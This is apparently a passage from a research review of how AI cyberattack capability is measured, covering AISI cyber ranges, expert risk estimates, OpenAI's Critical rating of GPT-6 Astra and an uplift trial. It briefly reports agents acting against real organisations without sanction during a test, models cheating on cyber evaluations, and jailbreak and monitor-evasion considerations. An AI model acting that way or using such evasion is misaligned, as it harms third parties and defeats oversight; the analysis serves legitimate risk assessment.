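Attackers can exceed the evaluators' limit without technical skill or much money. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. If a Kimi K3 run cost the same as a GLM-5.2 run and one in ten runs succeeded, each completed chain would cost about $460, compared with the $3,500 to $5,000 of expert time calculated above.

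AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model stops getting further as the limit rises. This seems to be the right test for calling a step a bottleneck, because if agents still get further with every increase, the point where they stall reflects the evaluator's budget more than the step itself.

### Why an agent stalls

An agent may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step, or because it has the skill but loses track of its plan after hours of work. AISI acknowledges that its step counts can't separate these two explanations. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, introduces another multi-stage test in *CyScenarioBench* and reports that the second problem is common. It found that models often do well at individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence, follow an operation that branches or recover from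 their own mistakes. In such cases no single step is the bottleneck.

Evaluators could separate the two explanations by starting a fresh agent at the step where the first one stalled, with the earlier steps already done. If the fresh agent succeeds, the step itself wasn't the problem, and an attacker could get past it by restarting the agent with good notes.

A stalled agent also provides no evidence about the steps it never reached. AISI built the Cooling Tower range to test attacks on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking operational technology, since it hadn't reached those steps. About a month later the newer checkpoint finished the whole range, so the industrial steps can't have been much of a barrier once an agent reached them. But an agent could just as well have got past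 one hard step and then met a harder one, so step counts can show that a step stops an agent, but not that it is the only one that would.

The results are for agents working alone, but an attacker can help. Suppose an agent always reaches step 18 of 32, gets past it one time in ten, and then finishes the chain four times in five. Alone, it completes 8% of its attempts. If a person gets it past step 18 every time, perhaps with a single hint, it completes 80%, and the person has done only one step. But one hint will achieve very little if the remaining steps contain several similar obstacles, and the step count doesn't show whether they do. Solo results can therefore badly understate what an attacker working with an agent could do.

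Help could also come from another AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers at the policy institute RAND observed one model building on progress another model had already made in a target system, which saved time and money. An attacker could do this deliberately by passing a stalled attack to a model with different strengths.

Completed steps can also mislead, because an evaluator may count a shortcut around a step as completing it and credit the agent with a skill it may not have. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

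### No defenders and a head start

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no security staff and little defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the first completed runs that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

Even modest defences could greatly reduce how often an agent finishes all 32 steps. If defenders had a 2% chance of catching and removing the intruder at each step, an agent that would otherwise finish 60% of its attempts would finish about 31%. With a 5% chance at each step, it would finish about 12%. In practice, the chance of detection varies between steps, and a careful agent might avoid most of it, but the range gives an agent no reason to be careful. The models that finish most often might be noisy ones that a real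 security team would catch early.

The agents also start with access to the network, whereas real intruders have to choose a target and find a way in. In Google DeepMind's cost survey, the three phases that mostly come before an intruder gets inside (reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery) made up 63% of the average cost of an attack. An agent that finishes The Last Ones has therefore skipped what may be the more expensive part of a real attack. Anterola and colleagues use results from this range in their proposal for common risk thresholds, but as a proxy for what a model can do, not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

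### A harder range

AISI has started to add defences. A third range, "Doing Life", resembles The Last Ones but has antivirus software on every machine, disables older and weaker protocols, and requires network traffic to be cryptographically signed to prevent tampering in transit. When Anthropic published the results in June 2026, no model had got past step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model, although Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

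This is the closest thing in AISI's results to a last missing step, since agents complete almost the entire chain and then fail near the end, but it may not be one. AISI expected higher token limits to improve performance, and no agent has reached step 23, so we don't know whether that step is also difficult. In The Last Ones, the best run in the first study ended ten steps short, and a model finished the chain within months.

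Doing Life still has no active defenders, so nobody acts on the detections its security tools record. If AISI published the step at which each run first triggered an alert, readers could estimate how many completed runs a security team would have had a chance to stop. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

Public range results have become scarcer since the summer. As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed none after the Kimi K3 assessment. This may be partly because agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, didn't give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1. The cyber capability tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model all concern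 finding or exploiting software flaws, and none is a range.

Other tests suggest that models have continued to improve at multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model raised the average success rate on CyScenarioBench from 27% to 59%. This result can't be converted into a number of steps on AISI's ranges, but it makes it unlikely that the newest models would still stop where the summer's models did.

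## Expert estimates for each step of an attack

A cyber range leaves out much of a real attack, including security staff who respond and victims who refuse to pay. Researchers can also ask specialists how likely each step is to succeed, and treat steps with a low chance of success as bottlenecks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) collected such estimates for nine kinds of attack, with and without AI, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

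### Splitting an attack into steps

Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. In the simplest, an amateur alters invoices, and in the most advanced, a leading state's hackers steal weapons designs. Murray and colleagues calculated each scenario's expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

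They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the results can't show how much AI helps attackers in general. Google DeepMind's basket of attacks has the same weakness.

To estimate the chance of success, the team kept only those of the 14 tactics then listed in ATT&CK where failure would end the attack. For tactics with several routes, the model distinguishes attackers who can try every route from those who can try only one. The second group's chance of success is at most that of their best route.

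An intruder may use the same tactic repeatedly, for example by moving from machine to machine. For each tactic, the experts gave a single probability covering every use of it in the attack. This kept the number of questions manageable but made each question harder to answer.

Only one scenario had a panel of human experts. In that scenario, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The team used past incidents and industry statistics to estimate the group's chances without AI, and one specialist reviewed the estimates.

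| Step | Chance without AI | Most that AI could multiply it by | What the panel expected from better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access (getting in) | 60% | 1.7 | Little at first, then a jump, possibly to nearly 100% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | 2.0 | A fairly steady rise, perhaps mainly for weaker groups |
| Privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions) | 70% | 1.4 | A slight rise, with wide disagreement about strong AI |
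| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 65% | 1.5 | Wide disagreement |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 1.25 | Little at first, then a sharp rise |
| Payment (the victim pays) | About 30% | 3.3 | Some of the widest disagreement of all |

Payment is the step least likely to succeed. It is up to the victim, so a hacking test provides very little information about it. Some panelists thought AI might make criminals more persuasive or help them find more damaging data. Others replied that company policy largely determines whether victims pay, and that professional negotiators would outmatch the AI.

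### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

The experts based their estimates on two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real software flaws reported for rewards. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five from each. They then asked, for example, how likely the group is to succeed at lateral movement if an AI can do a given task and every easier one. With ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

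Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, which makes them hard to place on such a scale. The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues came from an OpenAI model that had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113, which is about the total for the 14 easiest tasks. The team therefore treated the model as able to do those 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of them, and as unable to do the three harder ones it had solved.

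The human panel's scale was also coarse. On Cybench, the researchers judged that the best model could solve tasks that took the fastest human team up to about 45 minutes. The nearest easier task they had shown the panel took 11 minutes, so they used the panel's answers for that task. This probably made the estimates for AI at the time too low.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios by playing five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. However, the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to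 70% lower. The humans predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. The simulated experts may therefore be a reasonable substitute for identifying which step AI helps with, but a poor one for estimating how much harm will follow.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Many runs produced a distribution of possible losses. Drawing all the values in a run from the same expert keeps a pessimist's estimates together, so the distribution preserves disagreements between experts that averaging each step would have hidden.

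### Which steps gain most from AI

Murray and colleagues calculated how much each step contributed to the rise in the overall chance of success. They used logarithms because the steps' probabilities are multiplied together, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. For example, if AI raises execution from 50% to 75% and impact from 80% to 90%, the overall chance rises by 69%, and execution accounts for about 77% of the rise on the log scale. These shares don't show whether the overall gain was large or small.

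The paper's summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the steps that gain most from AI. The detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern varied considerably between scenarios. Initial access was among the most important steps in many, but in some its estimated chance of success fell when attackers had AI.

In the ransomware scenario, the experts estimated only these five steps and payment. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. This was reasonable, since AI could raise the success rate of such a step by at most 18% (from 85% to 100%). But it means the list of five partly reflects which steps the researchers asked about.

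Some of the falls also look like a side effect of the method. The team's no-AI estimate for the number of ransomware groups was most likely 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. If those figures are the limits of the distribution the team used for such quantities, the average is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI changes nothing and keeps 10 as the most likely number, but gives a narrower range of 8 to 12. The average drops to 10, and AI appears to reduce the number of groups by 26%. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges, and think this helps explain why the AI of the time appeared to lower the total risk in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

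### Steps that cannot fail

Reconnaissance doesn't fit easily into a model where every step either succeeds or fails. Almost anyone can find out something about a target, so this step rarely fails outright, but good research makes the rest of the attack much more likely to work. Resource development, which includes preparing malware and collecting email addresses, has the same problem.

Murray and colleagues often gave both steps a 100% chance of success. If an attacker can't do them at all, the model counts fewer attempts. If AI helps an attacker do them better, the experts are supposed to raise the chances of success at later steps. The researchers sometimes treated defence evasion the same way, because evading antivirus software is already part of running malicious code successfully.

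This avoids counting the same improvement twice, but it credits the improvement to the wrong step. If AI writes a better-researched scam email and more people click on it, the gain counts toward initial access. A developer reading the results might add safeguards against breaking in, even though the AI's contribution was research.

The assumption that reconnaissance and resource development always succeed also explains much of the difference between these results and Google DeepMind's cost survey. In that survey, reconnaissance and weaponization, which largely corresponds to resource development, made up 55% of the average cost. With a 100% chance of success, these steps can never appear as bottlenecks in the model, however long they take or however much they cost.

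### What a Bayesian network adds

A Bayesian network can represent how well a step is done as well as whether it succeeds. Each node in the diagram represents an uncertain factor, such as the quality of the reconnaissance, and each arrow shows that one node affects the probabilities of another. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend these networks for estimating when AI makes cyber risk intolerable.

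Here is a small example with invented numbers. Half of all attackers do good reconnaissance and half do poor reconnaissance.

| Reconnaissance | Chance of initial access | Chance of execution after access | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| Poor | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| All attackers | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The bottom row matches the ransomware scenario's values for these two steps. A pass-or-fail model would contain only that row, with reconnaissance at 100%. If AI made everyone's reconnaissance good, the chance of completing both steps would rise from 30% to 52%, but a reader couldn't tell from the model that reconnaissance was the reason.

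Analysts can also use the network to reason backward. If an attacker has completed both steps, the chance that their reconnaissance was good is 0.26 / 0.30, or about 87%. Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning. They also suggest updating the network as evidence arrives and varying each input to see which one changes the risk most, which is a direct way to search for bottlenecks.

Murray and colleagues use a simple Bayesian network in which success at each step depends only on the AI's benchmark score and success at the previous step. This is enough to calculate the overall chance of success, because reaching a step means having passed all the earlier ones, but not to trace how poor work at one step causes a failure several steps later.

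A more detailed network needs many more estimates. If a step depends on three factors, each with three levels, someone has to estimate its chance of success for each of 27 combinations. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that there is no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. Their example network, for phishing, illustrates the structure but doesn't calculate a risk.

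### Why one method gives 0.084 and another 0.60

Anterola and colleagues used step estimates from the ransomware scenario to model an attacker taking over a company's network. Multiplying the estimates gives a 0.084 chance of completing the chain. On The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates the same kind of attack, Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs, a rate of 0.60. They describe the two numbers as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

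The two numbers probably measure different things. Five of the seven borrowed values match the chances without AI in the ransomware table above. The other two are 0.90 for collecting data and 0.85 for exfiltration (getting the data out). So 0.084 seems to be the chance that a criminal group without AI succeeds against a company with basic defences, while 0.60 is how often an AI agent succeeded against a simulated network with almost no defences.

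Much of the gap disappears if the ransomware chain is made to look more like the range:

| Change to the ransomware chain | Chance of completion | How many times higher the range result is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 7.2 |
| The attacker starts inside the network | 0.139 | 4.3 |
| The attacker also doesn't need to encrypt anything | 0.174 | 3.4 |
| Malicious code also always runs | 0.348 | 1.7 |

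The first two changes are fairly safe assumptions, since the agents had access from the start and only had to reach a database. The third is a guess based on how little defensive software the range has, and the true effect may be smaller. The calculation also leaves out the difference between a human group and an AI agent, which could explain the rest of the gap or work in the opposite direction.

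Correlation between steps could also make the product too low. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at each of seven steps 90% of the time, and the other half only 50% of the time. An analyst who estimated every step for attackers in general would get 70% for each and multiply these to get 8%. The true chance of completing all seven steps is 24%, because the attackers who reach the later steps are mostly the skilled ones. About 89% of those who reach the last step complete it. Murray and colleagues asked the experts to assume success at the previous step, which should prevent this error. But the starting values came from separate statistics about different groups of attackers, so some of the error may remain.

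The estimates are also dated. The team assessed the best AI in October 2025, six months before any model finished The Last Ones, and put the best Cybench score at 55%. By July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, the best score was about 93%. That is close to what Murray and colleagues called saturation, the level at which their risk models predict significantly higher risk. An assessor using the study now should probably start from its estimates for saturation, at least for the steps tied to Cybench.

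The 0.60 estimate is also imprecise. With six successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. But even the lower bound is about three times 0.084, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt, and can easily differ several-fold depending on where counting starts. Murray and colleagues start counting when a group launches an exploit at a chosen target, while some industry statistics seem to count every scan or email. One total they found, 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, would mean that each criminal made about 500 a day. Anterola and colleagues use another value in their harm calculation, a 50% success rate for ransomware attacks on large companies without AI.

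Anterola and colleagues used the range result, 0.60, and estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm. Using 0.084 instead would lower the total only to about $52 billion, because most of it comes from phishing and other simple attacks. The estimate for skilled intrusions alone would fall from $18 billion to $2.5 billion.

### Why they name different bottlenecks

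According to Anterola and colleagues, the expert estimates show the largest gains from AI at initial access and execution, while the range study found bottlenecks at lateral movement and exfiltration. These findings are compatible because the experts judged where AI would help human attackers most, and the range study showed where AI agents got stuck. A step that AI can't yet do is a bottleneck for an agent working alone and will also show little gain in a study of how much AI helps.

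The designs of the two studies made some disagreement inevitable. Initial access couldn't be a bottleneck in the range because the agents began with it. Exfiltration couldn't appear among the largest gains in the ransomware scenario because its 85% chance of success was above the cutoff for asking the experts about it. Lateral movement is the only one of these four steps that both studies really examined, and members of the human panel disagreed widely about it. The simulated experts thought barriers between parts of a network would limit attackers however good their AI was, which is plausible if the target's network is well divided.

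Even the highest values that Anterola and colleagues considered plausible for lateral movement and exfiltration raise the product only to about 0.12, a fifth of the range result, so better estimates for those two steps wouldn't close the gap in success rates. It would be more useful for the experts to estimate each step of the range, with the same starting access and defences, before seeing how the agents did. If the product of those estimates was still far below the agents' completion rate, the cause would be errors in the estimates or dependence between the steps, and the results for each step would help locate the problem.

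## Exploit development and OpenAI's Critical threshold

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models could find unknown software flaws and write working exploits for them without an expert directing the work. Exploit writing is mostly part of weaponization, which was the most frequent bottleneck phase in Google DeepMind's cost survey. OpenAI's thresholds concern human involvement more than cost, so this section uses "bottleneck step" to mean a human-gated step, which is skilled work that doesn't happen unless a person does it.

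### Which people an attacker can do without

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the framework gives two ways of doing so. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions.

| Level | Exploits | Whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
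| High | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations | Automates end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets |
| Critical | Finds zero-days and develops working exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, "without human intervention" | Devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal" |

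A hardened target is one whose owners have closed off the easier ways in. At the High level, an attacker no longer needs a skilled person for every attack, so the number of skilled people no longer limits the number of attacks. At the Critical level, a person only has to state the goal.

Under OpenAI's definitions, though, a High model that automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets already leaves as little for a person to do as a Critical model does. The two levels differ mainly in which targets the model can attack this way and whether the attacks are new. OpenAI's reasons for separating them fit this reading, since it expects High models to increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and worries that Critical models could let a single actor cause a catastrophe.

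The exploit condition for Critical covers much less of the attack chain than the whole-attack condition. A model can meet the exploit condition when exploit development no longer needs human involvement, even if people still have to choose a victim, deliver the exploit, move through the network and collect the money.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. Its framework also requires a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also decides when the halt ends. The ratings also depend partly on judgment. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", but an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence before making a recommendation to the company's leadership.

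### From "cannot rule out" to a rating

OpenAI had treated some of its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It tightened security around the model, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls, and began monitoring all agentic use of Astra, including during training.

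The evaluators only had to find that they could no longer rule out Astra doing the work alone, which is a much easier standard to meet than showing that it could. This standard seems right, since a handful of failed attempts is weak evidence that a model will always fail. It also meant that OpenAI started strengthening its safeguards 27 days before release.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The company had earlier delayed parts of Astra's development without stopping all of it. It had paused some frontier training for two weeks after a security incident at Hugging Face that didn't involve Astra, and had held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. Whether this satisfied the framework's instruction to halt depends on when OpenAI had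 specified its Critical safeguards, and the full report on those safeguards is internal.

The announcement also paraphrased the threshold loosely. The framework's condition is "without human intervention", but the announcement describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step". If an expert stepped in twice in two days, the model could still fit the announcement's description, but it would not meet the framework's condition.

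### Finding flaws and exploiting them

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company replaced the tests it used for High ratings, including its capture-the-flag challenges, with harder ones because models were scoring too close to the maximum. The table compares Astra with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released on 22 September and rated High.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
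|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Exploit 20 flaws too new to be in Astra's training data | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws, out of 183 | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 targets, nearly all through unknown flaws | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol is much larger at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Astra scored 1.3 times as high on SEC-Bench Pro, but exploited recent flaws 5.7 times as often and broke into ten times as many Sandbox Bench targets. Part of this contrast is an artefact, since GPT-6 Sol scored 66% on SEC-Bench Pro and no model could score five times that. Comparing the odds of success avoids this problem, and Astra's odds were still about three times GPT-6 Sol's at finding flaws and about eight times at exploiting recent ones. On these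 tests, the Critical model therefore differs from the High ones mostly in exploit development, as the High models were already fairly good at finding flaws.

OpenAI warns that the perfect ExploitBench score may be inflated, because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it had memorized.

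The drop from 100% to 31.5% on recent flaws may not measure this inflation accurately, because the two scores probably don't count the same thing. ExploitBench gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds completely. The newer score seems to be an average over attempts, since 31.5% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number. If every attempt had a 31.5% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 85% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some flaws are harder than others and extra attempts don't help with a flaw the model can never exploit.

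The best result from several attempts is often the more relevant measure for attackers, because they can develop exploits entirely on their own machines, where nobody else notices a failure.

### What people still supplied

To test more directly whether Astra could work "without human intervention", OpenAI's experts gave it a real, hardened browser and operating system to attack in a laboratory. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the research.

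Astra produced a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours. The browser exploit took 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released version, so they asked it to adapt its exploit to that version, which took another 12 hours.

People therefore set the goal, chose the target, and checked the result. They also supplied the source code, working copies of the product, standard research tools, and enough computing for up to 64 subagents (helper agents that the main one can direct). Little of this takes skill, but some of it may be hard to get. For many important systems, an attacker would have to work without the source code because it isn't public. The lack of source code may not hold Astra back much, because it solved 99.2% of the challenges in a reverse engineering test when given four tries at each. GPT-5.6 Sol,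 OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 68.7%.

The check on the browser result is the most interesting human contribution, because it did require expertise. An amateur might not have noticed the missing protections, but could have tried the exploit on a copy of the released browser, seen it fail, and told Astra. Experts are much easier to replace at a step where anyone can see whether the attempt worked.

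Two products are few for a threshold that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The Sandbox Bench results and the outside tests described below add support, but OpenAI still had to extrapolate. Most of the published evidence also concerns the exploit condition, and there is less on whether Astra could plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended organisation.

### Permission in place of expertise

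After finding that exploit development no longer needed an expert, OpenAI made Astra's help with it depend on the user's permissions. Under the default settings, Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw. It completed 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders whose identity OpenAI has verified.

Both numbers come from the same model, so OpenAI chose to impose this restriction. It protects only as well as OpenAI can tell defenders from attackers. The company requires extra account security for individual Daybreak Blue users and includes stolen accounts among the risks it plans for.

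Other safeguards apply to everyone. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The tests excluded production safeguards, which include classifiers that can block a response while the model is writing it. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks in the protected system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found some that helped with exploit development and added protections against them. A separate system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end the task.

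OpenAI assesses misuse across whole operations because a user can spread an attack over several sessions or accounts so that each request looks acceptable. For each catastrophic scenario, it considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs, which is close to Google DeepMind's definition of a bottleneck. OpenAI's approach suggests a weakness in any plan to guard only the hardest step, because a monitor has to recognise that step and an attacker has good reason to disguise it.

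### How OpenAI rated later models

The High rating for GPT-6 Sol shows that OpenAI doesn't give a whole generation of models the same label. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the cyber tests, and OpenAI gave it the older model's safeguards.

OpenAI's 5 November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduced a version specialised for security research. OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The model developed working exploits for 948 known flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test setup. Only a select group of approved customers could use it at first.

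OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The Sol line went from High to Critical in eight weeks. OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier ones, and adjusted their refusals for high-risk requests. Safeguards don't necessarily improve with capability, so a safeguard that was good enough for one Critical model needs testing again on the next.

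### What Irregular found

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, using three sets of challenges. The most realistic, FrontierCyber, consists of real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Assuming the same price per token, successful runs across Irregular's tests cost roughly a third as much with Astra as with Sol.

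Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, but its predictions didn't match the models' results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, so the predictions may work at that level. Below it, an assessor would have been wrong to expect AI to fail first at the tasks rated hardest.

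Irregular's Atomic Challenges each test a single skill. Astra succeeded every time at network attack simulation (GPT-5.6 Sol: 94%) and at vulnerability research and exploitation (GPT-5.6 Sol: 85%). At evasion, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, so the two it never solved must both have been evasion challenges.

Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is in tension with a rating that depends on hardened systems, and with OpenAI's own browser and operating system results. The two companies may mean different things, since OpenAI writes "hardened" and Irregular writes "fully hardened". They may also have given Astra different amounts of time and computing. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a good reason to give OpenAI's successes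 more weight than Irregular's failures. But Irregular's result suggests that Astra couldn't reliably break into the best-protected systems.

### Has evasion replaced exploitation as the weak point?

In Google DeepMind's 2025 test, the order was reversed. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at operational security (40%) and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). A reader comparing the two results might conclude that AI has since mastered exploitation and made little progress at operational security.

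The two sets of challenges aren't directly comparable because they contain different tasks, and nobody has matched them for difficulty. A model could score 100% on one set of exploitation challenges and much less on another. "Operational security" and "evasion" are related but may not cover the same skills. Google DeepMind measured the share of challenges that Gemini solved within 30 commands, while Irregular averaged success rates. Each category also contains few challenges.

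Exploitation has almost certainly improved, because Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real products, which is much harder than solving a typical capture-the-flag puzzle. For evasion, the difference between 40% and 52% is consistent with an improvement, a decline or no change.

Comparing two models on the same challenges is more reliable. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, exploitation rose by 15 percentage points and evasion rose by one. This may be because a model can check whether an exploit works, but can't easily check whether a security team would have noticed it. If so, evasion will probably keep improving more slowly than exploitation until developers or attackers have realistic defenders to practise against.

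### A network with no planted way in

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a newer test relevant to the condition about whole attacks, a cyber range called Zero Energy. The range simulates a company network whose design has had a security review. AISI didn't deliberately leave a way in, so a model has to find its own attack path.

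GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this range. GPT-6 Astra, also rated Critical, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every time.

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, had no success against Irregular's fully hardened targets. The two results are compatible if a network is easier to attack than its best-protected part. An intruder needs only one path through, and may be able to go around any component that is too hard to break.

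Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, so an attacker not blocked by those safeguards could afford many attempts. But because there were no defenders, Zero Energy did not test evasion, the skill at which Irregular had found Astra weakest.

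### People hacking with and without AI

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that, unlike these tests, included attackers who needed help. AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 and published the results in May. The 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI, attempted three end-to-end attack chains. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

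The trial found little clear uplift. Most of the estimated effects of AI access on completing a chain were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

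A trial of this size could easily miss a large effect. Suppose half of the participants were novices, about 40 with AI and 40 without, and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%. The margin of error on that 18-point difference would be nearly 20 points either way. To detect such an effect four times out of five, the researchers would have needed almost 100 novices in each group. The problem was worse on the harder chains, where both groups nearly always failed, so comparing them can't show much about how AI helps.

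The speed figures are also limited because they include only people who finished, and AI may change who finishes. If AI helps slower novices finish, their times count in the AI group's average, while similar novices in the other group are left out. The true speedup could then be larger than 2.2 times.

Despite these limits, the trial's control group can show how often people would have succeeded without the model, which a test of the model alone can't. The design also lets researchers compare novices with more skilled people, which matters because the threshold depends on whose expertise an attacker can do without.

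The trial also showed that getting started is a bottleneck. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. A model working alone doesn't get discouraged, so testing it that way can't show how many would-be attackers give up at the beginning. If AI keeps more of them going, it could increase the number of attempts even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

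Refusals also slowed participants down, an effect that a test with safeguards switched off can't measure. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Follow-up requests take little effort, so refusals are a weak barrier unless the developer also acts against users who keep asking.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future measurements focus on bottleneck tasks, where a small amount of uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Their results are too old to show which tasks those are now. OpenAI released Astra about seven months after the trial ended, and a participant who could hand it the whole chain would have much less to do. A new trial with a Critical model could give one group the public version and another group a version with the safeguards off. The difference between the groups' results would show how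 much protection the safeguards provide now that the model can do most of the work.

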